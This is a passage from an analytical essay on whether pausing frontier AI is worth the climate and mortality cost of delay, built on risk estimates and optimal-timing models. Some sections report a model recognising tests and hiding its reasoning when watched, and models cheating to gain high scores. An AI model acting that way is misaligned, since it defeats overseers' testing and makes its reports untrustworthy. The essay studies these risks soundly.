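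According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project hopes that AI will help with political will. Its researchers imagine forecasting systems so reliable that voters and politicians come to trust their warnings about bad policies. A country might come to accept, based on such a system's forecasts, that it had underestimated its climate losses. The system would be more capable than today's forecasters but could still be a tool in Aguirre's sense, because it would only give advice.

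### Capability or uptake

When few people use a technology, spreading it often does more good than improving it, because its total benefit is roughly what it saves each user multiplied by the share of people who use it. Suppose a program cuts a building's energy use by 10% and a fifth of buildings have it, for a total saving of 2%. Improving the program so that it saves 12% would raise the total to 2.4%, while installing the original in another fifth of buildings would raise it to 4%.

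CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* makes the same point with early cars. French and German engineers led the world for decades, but roads were poor and companies like Daimler built less than one car per worker. Cars stayed expensive and not very useful, so few people bought them. AI in energy is in a similar position today, since the IEA sees no momentum towards widespread adoption of tools that already exist. In buildings and grids, AI's use is now clearly limited more by slow adoption than by what the technology can do.

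A pause could still do harm. If every new system took ten years to spread regardless of what came before it, a three-year pause now would delay some benefits expected in the late 2030s by three years. A pause does less harm if users have a backlog of systems to adopt, because a hospital or utility can spend those three years installing what is already available. The energy industry seems to have a large backlog, but a laboratory that adopts each new model within weeks has almost none, so a pause would affect it immediately.

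Making AI more capable can also increase its adoption. Chatbots spread quickly because people needed only a browser and could ask for what they wanted in ordinary language. An agent that could connect a utility's incompatible databases by itself would remove one of the obstacles to adopting older tools. This supports building more capable AI, but the task requires only the skill of a competent software engineer, which is far short of superintelligence.

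### Who would pay for the tools

Advocates of speed can object that investment in the frontier also funds the rest of AI. Investors finance huge data centres because they expect much more capable models, and ordinary users get cheaper computing and better software as a result. If a treaty ruled out those models for a decade, some investors would take their money elsewhere.

The objection matters little for wind forecasts, which need very little computing power, but it matters more for general models, which cost a lot to run. One policy Kokotajlo suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. A company that now splits its chips evenly between the two would have 60% more computing power for customers without buying more chips. But it might also buy fewer chips in future, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Under Plan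 A, investors could still hope for returns, because companies would keep selling better models until the mid-2030s.

### When using AI means advancing it

A rule that favours customers' use of AI over AI research works only if the two can be told apart, which gets harder as AI does more of the research. An agent that repairs a bank's software can also repair the software that trains the next model. When an AI company uses its own product more, it adopts AI and advances the frontier at the same time. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last.

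Governments could promote every use of AI except rapidly advancing AI through automated research. Plan A would prohibit that use and open the frontier training centres to outside scrutiny, while keeping the data centres that serve customers private. Inspectors could look for large training runs without reading anyone's conversations. They would have much more trouble telling other customers from a few researchers renting computing power to test a new algorithm.

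One critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks this weakness is fatal. The critic expects that if researchers can still share ideas, they will find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, and so wants to restrict publication as well. Defenders of Plan A replied that it does include serious attempts to slow work on algorithms. One reader estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case controlling chips would also control most of the research. Even this critic, who would ban all new models, would let people keep using those already in wide use, reasoning that they probably can't cause a loss of human control.

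Adoption also advances the frontier more gradually, because every new customer gives companies a reason to build more data centres, and they can later use the same chips for training. Kokotajlo fears that if the agreement broke down after years of growth, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A proposes to make sure that each side can destroy data centres built after the deal. But by then hospitals, power grids and most of the economy would be running on those data centres, so a government would find it very hard to order their destruction.

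## How the climate risk of a year's delay compares with the AI risk

If a pause in frontier AI delayed better energy tools, the extra warming would depend on how much extra carbon dioxide was emitted as a result. The best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, is 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes emitted, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

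A more recent UN estimate is close to this. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly Emissions Gap Report compares countries' climate policies with their goals. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the latest edition finds that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. That is 0.5°C per trillion tonnes, and rounding could explain the difference between the two estimates.

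### From tonnes to degrees and deaths

Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Losing one year of savings on that scale would add 0.0014 to 0.0024°C of warming. The upper limit would be reached if advanced AI ended all carbon dioxide emissions as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then add about 43 billion tonnes, the total for 2026, including emissions from clearing forests, in Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That would cause about 0.019°C of warming. Even on this assumption, it would take about five years of delay to warm the world by 0.1°C. With the savings Stern and colleagues estimated, it would take about 40 to 70 years.

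Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many extra people would die from heat or cold by 2100 for each additional tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. He reviewed studies of how warming affects death rates and added the result to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. His central estimate, which assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, is 2.26 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, or one death per 4,434 tonnes, which is what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. With 2.4°C of warming, the estimate falls to 1.07 deaths per 10,000 tonnes.

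Applied to a year's delay, his figures give these results:

| Extra emissions from a year's delay | Extra warming | Deaths by 2100, 4.1°C path | Deaths by 2100, 2.4°C path | Equivalent cut in extinction risk (4.1°C path) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion tonnes (the IEA's estimate) | 0.0006°C | 0.3 million | 0.15 million | 0.004 points |
| 3.2 billion tonnes (Stern and colleagues, low) | 0.0014°C | 0.7 million | 0.3 million | 0.009 points |
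| 5.4 billion tonnes (Stern and colleagues, high) | 0.0024°C | 1.2 million | 0.6 million | 0.015 points |
| 43.3 billion tonnes (all carbon dioxide) | 0.019°C | 9.8 million | 4.6 million | 0.12 points |

The last column shows the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would save as many lives on average as are lost on the hotter path. It is calculated by dividing the deaths on that path by the eight billion people now alive.

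McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research would lower the AI risk by a full percentage point, which would save 80 million lives on average. In Bressler's model, holding warming to 2.4°C instead of 4.1°C would save fewer lives, 74 million, over the whole century. If McAleese's guess is anywhere near right, the extra carbon from a year's delay is a very weak reason to hurry. The tens of millions of deaths each year from ageing and disease are a much stronger reason.

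### The path to 4.1°C

The 4.1°C path is much hotter than current forecasts. The Mail & Guardian reports that UNEP now expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C.

These forecasts change from year to year. The 2025 edition forecast 2.3–2.5°C of warming under countries' pledges, and the previous edition forecast 3.1°C under current policies, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) quotes a co-author of the new report who blames the worse outlook on the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and on upward revisions of past emissions. Under current policies, warming would continue after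 2100.

The warming path matters because deaths rise faster than temperature. In Bressler's central estimate, climate change causes around 100,000 extra deaths a year below 2°C of warming, but more than four million a year at 4°C. A tonne of carbon dioxide therefore does more harm in a hotter world. Drawing a straight line between his two paths gives about 1.35 deaths per 10,000 tonnes at 2.8°C. At that rate, losing a year of the emissions savings estimated by Stern and colleagues would cause 0.4 to 0.7 million deaths, rather than 0.7 to 1.2 million.

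The figures in the bottom row of the table are even more exaggerated. If AI could end all carbon dioxide emissions in the next decade or so, warming would probably stop well below 2.4°C, and each tonne emitted before then would do less harm than on either path. So 9.8 million deaths can't be right for that case, and 4.6 million is probably too high.

### What the death estimate leaves out

On the 4.1°C path, Bressler's high estimate is 6.78 deaths per 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, three times his central estimate. His low estimate is negative, presumably because milder winters would prevent more deaths than hotter summers would cause. At the high estimate, even a full year of the world's carbon dioxide emissions would cause about 29 million deaths, equivalent to 0.4 percentage points of extinction risk.

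He also counts only deaths from temperature and leaves out war, hunger, flooding and infectious disease. *Global health 2050*, published in 2024, explains that researchers find these effects hard to quantify because climate change affects health in many ways at once, nobody knows how well societies will adapt, and the worst possibilities, such as mass migration, have little precedent.

The estimate also stops in 2100, when the harm from each tonne is still growing. On the hotter path, a million tonnes emitted in 2020 causes 226 deaths by the end of the century, 40 of them in the last five years. If deaths continued at that rate through the next century, there would be another 800. The 1.2 million deaths from a year's delay would then become about 5.5 million, equivalent to 0.07 percentage points of extinction risk. But counting people who live in the 2100s would also increase the harm from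 an AI disaster.

Another omission is air pollution, which does its harm much sooner. Burning coal and oil produces fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts. Bressler cites an estimate of 3.4 million deaths a year from outdoor air pollution, though only part of that pollution comes from fossil fuels. If advanced AI ended all fossil fuel use on arrival, a year's delay might therefore cause up to a few million more deaths. The number would be much smaller if AI brought only the emissions cuts that Stern and colleagues estimate.

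*Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary*, a 2026 forecast, provides a rough check on Bressler's central figure of 0.6 million deaths for the 2.4°C path. It starts from 0.21 million deaths a year from cardiovascular disease due to heat, and projects 0.52 million heat deaths a year at 2°C of warming and 0.78 million at 2.5°C. If deaths rise steadily between those two temperatures, an extra 0.0024°C would cause about 1,200 more deaths a year, or around 80,000 between 2035 and 2100. That is far below Bressler's figure, but the forecast seems to cover a narrower range of deaths. In both, the harm from each further rise in temperature grows as the world warms.

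### Carbon dioxide and its equivalents

The estimate by Stern and colleagues includes other greenhouse gases, but the IPCC's 0.45°C applies only to carbon dioxide. Up to 3 billion of the 5.4 billion tonnes would come from replacing meat and dairy, largely by cutting methane, which is short-lived. The conversion therefore overstates the lasting warming from a delay and understates the warming in the first years. Excluding the savings from meat and dairy leaves 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes a year, so a year's delay would add about 0.001°C.

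Comparing a saving that includes methane with emissions of carbon dioxide alone can also make AI's contribution look larger than it is. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts 2025 emissions of all greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the Global Carbon Project puts carbon dioxide alone at 42.8 billion tonnes. The saving of 5.4 billion tonnes includes methane, so it should be compared with the first total, of which it is 9%, rather than the second, of which it is nearly 13%.

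### McAleese's comparison of existential risks

Counts of deaths in either direction may not persuade people who care mainly about humanity's survival. McAleese compares the existential risks directly, using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He puts it at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and another 1 in 10,000 for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers combined. Together these state risks come to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year.

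McAleese compares this with his own guess about AI. Ord estimates a 10% risk from AI this century, but assumes that people will work hard to make it safe. McAleese thinks the risk would be 90% or more without any such work, and he estimates 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022. He then supposes that fifty years of steady research would remove nearly all of that risk, a reduction of one percentage point a year. He argues that such rough numbers are good enough because the two figures being compared differ about 300-fold.

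His guess could therefore be far too high without changing the result. If a year of research lowered AI risk by only 0.003 percentage points, it would offset a year of all the state risks combined. Climate change alone accounts for 0.001 percentage points a year, so the guess could be a thousand times too high before climate change became a reason to hurry.

McAleese goes too far when he says that people could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without accumulating significant state risk. At 0.003% a year, the total would be about 3%, nearly a third of Ord's estimate for AI. His own assumptions don't justify such a long delay anyway, since under them alignment research would be complete in about fifty years.

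Technologies that don't exist yet are a much better reason for haste. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century, the same chance for unforeseen dangers, and a 1 in 50 chance for other human-made dangers. McAleese combines these into about 8%, or 0.08% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A year's delay would then increase total risk only if his guess about alignment research were more than about 12 times too high. If the whole 8% fell within twenty years, the risk would be 0.4% a year during that period, and the guess would need to be only two and a half times too high.

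An even spread is also misleading for climate change, but in the opposite direction. A delay raises climate risk by adding carbon dioxide, but dividing Ord's figure by 100 treats each year without superintelligence as another year of exposure to a constant danger, like that from asteroids. Under current policies, the world will warm by about another 1.4°C by 2100, and the 0.0024°C from the delay is less than a fifth of 1% of that. If existential risk from climate change rose in proportion to further warming, the delay would add about 0.0002% rather than 0.001%. The risk probably rises more steeply at high temperatures, so 0.001% may be closer to the truth, but it isn't obviously too low.

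### How much the estimates of AI risk differ

Almost any delay looks worthwhile if AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, but many forecasters give much lower numbers. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave human-level AI an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and another survey in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on such risks, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38%.

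Someone who believes the total risk is 0.38% can't also believe that a year's research would lower it by a whole percentage point. A fairer test keeps McAleese's proportion, in which each year removes one-fiftieth of the starting risk:

| Estimate of AI risk | Total | Cut from a year's research (points) | Relative to climate change (0.001) | Relative to other new technologies (0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
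| McAleese, for 2022 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 times | 12 times |
| 2014 survey, average | 18% | 0.36 | 360 times | 4.5 times |
| Ord | 10% | 0.2 | 200 times | 2.5 times |
| Later survey, median | 5% | 0.1 | 100 times | 1.3 times |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 0.06 | 60 times | 0.8 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.0076 | 8 times | 0.1 times |

Climate change doesn't justify hurrying under any of these estimates. Under the last two, the risk from dangerous technologies such as engineered viruses does justify it, provided that a superintelligence would protect people from them. The choice between hurrying and waiting therefore depends far more on these technologies than on climate change.

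The rows aren't strictly comparable. Ord estimates the chance of any existential catastrophe, the tournament figures cover only extinction, and the surveys asked about different outcomes. The last column also compares each group's estimate of AI risk with Ord's estimate of the risk from other technologies. The superforecasters thought those other risks were smaller too, and put extinction from all causes at about 1% by 2100. Excluding AI leaves roughly 0.6%, or a little under 0.01% a year. By their own estimates, a year's delay would remove about as much risk as it added.

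### Extreme warming

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change may be too low, because researchers haven't studied the worst outcomes in much depth. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that warming of 3°C or more has been neglected, and that such warming could lead to catastrophe through hunger, extreme weather, conflict and disease.

This is a good reason for more research, and UNEP's numbers support it. The 2.8°C expected under current policies is close to that level, and it is not a worst case. Even UNEP's lowest-warming path, which peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, has only a 66% chance of staying within that range. The planet might also be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC's central figure implies. At the top of the IPCC's likely range, 0.63°C per trillion tonnes, a year's delay would add as much as 0.0034°C in Stern and colleagues' case, and 0.027°C if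 AI would have ended all carbon dioxide emissions.

But neglected dangers would have to make climate change a thousand times as dangerous as Ord thinks to match McAleese's one percentage point a year, and an existential catastrophe this century would then be practically certain. If the superforecasters are right about AI, the risk from climate change would have to be only about eight times Ord's figure, or 0.8% a century. Someone who thinks that AI is fairly safe and that scientists have badly underestimated extreme warming could therefore reasonably see climate change as a reason to hurry, but they would still have to show that delaying AI adds enough carbon dioxide to matter.

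### Tipping points

Tipping points also complicate the calculation. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that people can't easily reverse. If one lies just ahead, a tiny amount of warming could do far more damage than an average would suggest. Coral reefs may already have passed theirs, because the present 1.4°C of warming is too much for most tropical reefs to survive, according to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*. Ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest could suffer severe and lasting changes at less than 2°C of warming.

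Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, but a simple example puts a limit on the danger. Suppose a catastrophic threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3°C. If the world is warming through that range, an extra 0.0024°C has about a 1 in 600 chance of pushing it past the threshold. Even if crossing the threshold were certain to destroy humanity, the delay would add only 0.16 percentage points of risk, about a sixth of McAleese's guess for a year's research. An extra 0.019°C would have a 1.3% chance of pushing the world past the threshold, so the climate and AI risks would be equal if crossing it had about a three in four chance of destroying humanity.

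No known tipping point is nearly that deadly. Losing the Amazon would be a disaster for South America and the species that live there, and the melting of an ice sheet would eventually flood coastal cities. But these changes would mostly take decades or centuries, giving people time to move, adapt or perhaps intervene. Having several tipping points raises the chance of crossing at least one, and crossing one might make crossing another more likely, but this wouldn't change the comparison much unless most of them were catastrophic for the whole world.

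For some places, a small global change is already a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that the five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise expected by 2050 would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific and turn fresh water salty. People on low-lying islands may lose their countries without any effect on humanity's survival, so a comparison of existential risks gives their loss almost no weight. But a year of AI delay would also add very little to that loss.

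Carbon removal might reverse some of the warming from a delay. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 will require removing about 320 billion tonnes and, according to the Mail & Guardian, warns that this may not be achievable. If it is, making up for the emissions cuts lost in one year would add 1% to 2% to that total. Otherwise, the extra warming and any damage it does to reefs or ice sheets would be effectively permanent.

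### Climate change as a cause of other dangers

Climate change could also threaten humanity indirectly. McAleese suggests that it might cause conflict over water and other resources, and that worse relations between countries would make it harder to agree on limits to dangerous technologies. Poorer and more desperate societies might also take greater risks. For example, a government facing repeated crop failures might rush to build a superintelligence in the hope of ending them, even if its scientists doubted it was safe.

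A war could also make climate change a sudden disaster. If countries cooled the planet for decades by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases kept building up, and a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would jump within a few years. Societies would have much less time to adapt than they would to gradual warming.

These indirect effects may be larger than the direct danger. Suppose climate change makes a war between great powers 10 percentage points more likely this century, and such a war would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points (both numbers are invented). The indirect risk would then be 1%, ten times Ord's estimate for climate change. A year's delay in AI would still account for only a small part of it. If the risk rises in proportion to further warming, the delay would add about 0.002 percentage points if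 it causes 0.0024°C of extra warming, and about 0.014 if it causes 0.019°C. The second figure would be a reason to hurry only under the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk.

Timing further weakens the argument, because carbon dioxide emitted during a short pause takes about ten years to have most of its effect on temperature, so it would do little to worsen international relations during the pause. The crises that might push governments into a reckless AI race in the 2030s will depend mostly on past emissions and on how well countries prepare for floods and failed harvests. Existing technology can help countries prepare and cut emissions further. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of this year's growth in world energy demand, though that is not yet enough for a lasting fall in emissions.

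## Whether waiting makes advanced AI safer

All of these comparisons depend on how much safer a year of research makes AI, and McAleese's figure of one percentage point was a guess. If the true figure is close to zero, a delay leads to more deaths and makes AI barely any safer. If it is large, even people who are very worried about engineered viruses should want to wait.

### When to stop waiting

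Damon Binder's 2021 model of the problem leads to a simple rule. Suppose that a superintelligence would protect humanity from every other danger if the launch went well, and would kill everyone if it went badly. Let *h* be the hazard rate from everything except AI, *r* the probability that a launch today would cause extinction, and *s* the rate at which safety research lowers *r*. If the risk starts at *r*<sub>0</sub>, humanity's chance of surviving a launch in year *t* is

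e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × (1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*st*</sup>).

The first part is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Another year's wait gains about *s* × *r*, because research has made the launch safer. It loses about *h* × (1 − *r*), because something else may destroy humanity before a launch that would have succeeded. The gain and the loss are equal when

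*r* = *h* / (*h* + *s*).

Humanity should wait if the risk is above that level and launch if it is below. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts Binder's condition in words, stating that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Here are the results if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year:

| Hazard that counts | *h* per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait | Slowest safety progress that justifies any wait |
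|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change alone | 0.001% | 0.02% | 138 years | 0.004% a year |
| Other dangerous technologies | 0.08% | 1.6% | 51 years | 0.3% a year |
| Actual death rate of people now alive | 0.8% | 14% | 7 years | 3.2% a year |
| Death rate if people have 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 33% | none | 10% a year |

The first two hazards come from Ord's estimates, and the last is the one in Bostrom's life-expectancy model. People who agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast research makes it safer could still want to launch in 2026, 2077 or 2164, depending on which hazard they use.

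They disagree less about the next few years. With a hazard of 0.08%, the first year of waiting adds a full percentage point to humanity's chance of survival and subtracts about 0.06 points. Waiting ten years raises that chance from 80% to 87%, and the other 41 years add only about seven points more. The case for waiting a few years therefore doesn't depend on safety research continuing steadily until 2077.

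If *s* is zero, the rule is to launch at once, however dangerous the system is, because a constant hazard will eventually destroy humanity and any chance of escape is better than none. But that conclusion holds only if nothing except superintelligence could ever reduce the hazard, and vaccines, treaties and cleaner energy all might.

A government that fears losing a war may also use a much higher *h* than humanity should. With *h* at 1% a year, it would launch once the AI risk fell below about 17%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 10% might persuade it to launch immediately. Without the technique, it would have delayed for nearly four years, which might have been long enough to reach an agreement with its rival and then wait for a much safer system. Safety research can therefore make the world more dangerous if it persuades such a government to launch too early.

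### Promising both safety and speed

Using the rule requires a value for *s*, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces. Gan then asks what a regulator could promise without that measurement. Proposals to slow AI usually include a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a deadline by which each new capability must arrive. The deadline exists because a rival could take the lead.

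The numbers in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project. The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Without any protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all of a laboratory's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, 12 more than at full speed. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could both meet the deadline and keep the danger under the ceiling.

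Gan suggests that, if safety research is productive enough, the laboratory should do only safety research at first and then follow its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can spend most of the rest on more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. At the productivity Gan assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and they lose 4.1%.

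This is encouraging only if the risk can realistically halve every 2.9 months, which would remove about 94% of it in a year. At McAleese's pace of one-fiftieth of the original risk a year, the same reduction would take about 47 years. The two figures don't describe the same effort, because Gan imagines a laboratory devoting all its resources to safety. Still, the gap is so wide that reasonable people can disagree widely about what a one-year pause would achieve.

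A pause also doesn't produce safety research by itself. If a laboratory stops training new models and uses all its chips to serve customers, it learns nothing new about safety. And a laboratory can do more safety research without pausing. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), describes a scenario in which customers give up about a tenth of their AI services during the 18 months and the computing power goes to safety research, most of it early on. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts out less worried, without delaying any new capability. That improvement requires little sacrifice, but few people would call 51% acceptable, and most of the reduction in the first scenario still depends on the extra time.

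### Whether researchers need stronger systems first

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system itself, so he recommends building AGI quickly and pausing afterwards. Some opponents of an early pause go further and argue that alignment theory from before large language models mostly misled people, and that researchers who can't test their ideas on new systems would go back to speculating.

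Paul Christiano wants AI companies to slow down now, until they have the security and risk management they would need to stop later (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots and ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of an AI takeover is about even if companies build AI as fast as they can.

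*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* gives Christiano's reason for doubting a late pause. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety, there is a good chance somebody would steal it or it would leak.

Under the stopping rule, a risk of theft can make it best to launch a much more dangerous system. Suppose that research on the finished system lowers its risk by 25% a year, the rate Bostrom uses for the second phase of his pause. With a background hazard of 0.08% a year, the best plan is to wait until the risk falls to about 0.3%. Now add a 10% chance each year that a thief takes the system and causes a disaster with it (an invented figure). The best plan is then to launch at a risk of almost 29%, because storing the system any longer would add more risk than research would remove. A long pause after AGI therefore requires excellent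 security, which companies would have to build beforehand.

People who favor a late pause also worry that if a country pauses now and nothing terrible happens, voters may refuse to pause again when it matters more. *ai pause the case for asap* argues that a first pause is at least as likely to make voters more willing to pause again, because the country will know it can. It adds that nobody can stop an industry at exactly the moment they choose, so people who wait until the danger is obvious will keep moving towards it while they try to stop.

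Fist and Khan adopt an intermediate position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They take the possible loss of new medicines seriously, but recommend that the United States prepare now to slow down automated AI research, choosing measures that will do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. More than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies had signed a letter asking for the same ability to slow this research. Preparing gives up little compared with a pause, but it helps only if someone acts on it in time.

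Safety researchers already have plenty to work on in today's models, without needing stronger ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect around half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

Both findings also count against Bostrom's hope that safety research will advance rapidly once the real system exists. In his model of testing, a system with a 30% chance of causing extinction fails 30% of its tests. If it recognised half the tests and behaved well in those, it would fail only 15% of all tests and look half as dangerous as it was. More capable systems may recognise more tests. Studying the real system is still better than studying a weak one because the results are more relevant, but they could also be harder to trust.

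### What OpenAI's pause achieved

After finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and test Astra further. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers then told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

The pause did produce useful information, namely that a test can't be relied on. Better security may also have reduced the chance of a theft or an escape. But Bostrom argues for testing on the assumption that a bad or unclear result delays the launch, and here it didn't. At a safety rate of 5% a year, a month's pause lowers a 20% risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At Gan's rate, a month with every chip devoted to safety would remove about a fifth of the risk. Nobody measured the risk before and after OpenAI's pause of a few weeks,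 so it can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

The same uncertainty applies to the short waits that Anthropic has promised. Amodei thinks capable models have made safety research more productive. Gan considers this view a reason for optimism, but thinks it doesn't give regulators a number they could use.

80,000 Hours says these pauses are short because of competition. Each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

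### Leaving safety research to AI

AI systems might raise *s* by doing the research themselves. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies heavily on this. But in a discouraging early sign, the newsletter *AI #194* reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, even though it is one of the most capable models available.

One possible reason is that good safety research is hard to grade. Developers can reward a model for correct mathematical proofs because a computer can check them, but nobody can check in advance whether a control method will work on a system smarter than the people grading the method. Christiano argues that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Such a model might write safety papers that impress reviewers but propose methods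 that don't work.

Automation could reduce the amount of safety work done for each advance in capability. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast (invented numbers). Safety researchers would get more done each month, but they would finish only 30% as much work before each new model arrives than they would without AI. During a pause, the same threefold speed-up would be a gain if the models aren't also improving. This supports a pause in which AI works only on safety, although a method that helps researchers understand a model can also help them build a stronger one.

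### How a pause could make things worse

A pause could do worse than waste time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a poorly implemented one could do more harm than good, and critics have described several ways this might happen.

One risk of a pause is an overhang, in which computing power or better methods accumulate while research is stopped and allow a sudden jump when it resumes. In Gan's scenario, available computing power quadruples every year, and the speed of research rises with its square root. If everyone stopped research for a year while chip factories kept running, it would resume at twice the speed at which it stopped. Development that would have taken 18 months would take about 11. The pause would therefore delay the final system by only about five months, and people would have less time to notice problems during development.

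That is a serious drawback, but a regulator can avoid most of it by also limiting the speed of development after the pause. Under Gan's plan, for example, the laboratory returns to its old pace and puts the surplus computing power into safety. The overhang causes harm if the pause ends all at once, for instance because a treaty collapses.

A pause could also shift work to less careful developers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's would carry 30%. A pause lowers the careful company's risk to 15% but gives the rival a one-in-three chance of finishing first. The average risk is still 20%, so the pause hasn't reduced it. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. On that estimate, the leading country could pause alone for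 several months without losing its lead, but it would need the rival's agreement to pause for several years.

This problem caused a public quarrel in November 2026. Scott Alexander attacked a strategy he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which companies stop and their employees resign whether or not anybody else does. He supports a global pause but doesn't expect to get one, and he fears SURA would remove careful people from the companies that build superintelligence anyway. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* answers that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

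In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its competitors don't follow. This limits the lead a rival could gain. Irving admits, when comparing his plan with others, that a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors are really responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

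A government would also need the power to enforce a pause. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's Claude Fable model. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the ban as proof that a government can stop an AI company, though he thought officials had acted clumsily and from bad motives. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, saw "a little bit of a small tyranny" in the ban, because rules without a clear structure can look selective and almost vengeful.

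A long pause would need wider inspection powers than a short one. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year as algorithms improved, it would fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would end up watching thousands of ordinary businesses. Laws could restrict how officials use what they learn, but people would have to place more trust in those laws as the pause went on.

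A campaign for a pause might also fail and still do damage. AI companies could respond by downplaying the risks and sidelining their own safety researchers, and opinion could become so polarised that legislators can't agree even on milder rules. Some companies were already resisting regulation before anyone seriously proposed a pause, so it is hard to know how much of this damage a campaign would cause.

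### Whether a pause would end

Critics disagree most sharply about whether a temporary pause would become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this account, AI advances because computing gets steadily cheaper and investors keep spending more. The spending depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave and be slow to return, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of reduced funding and interest.

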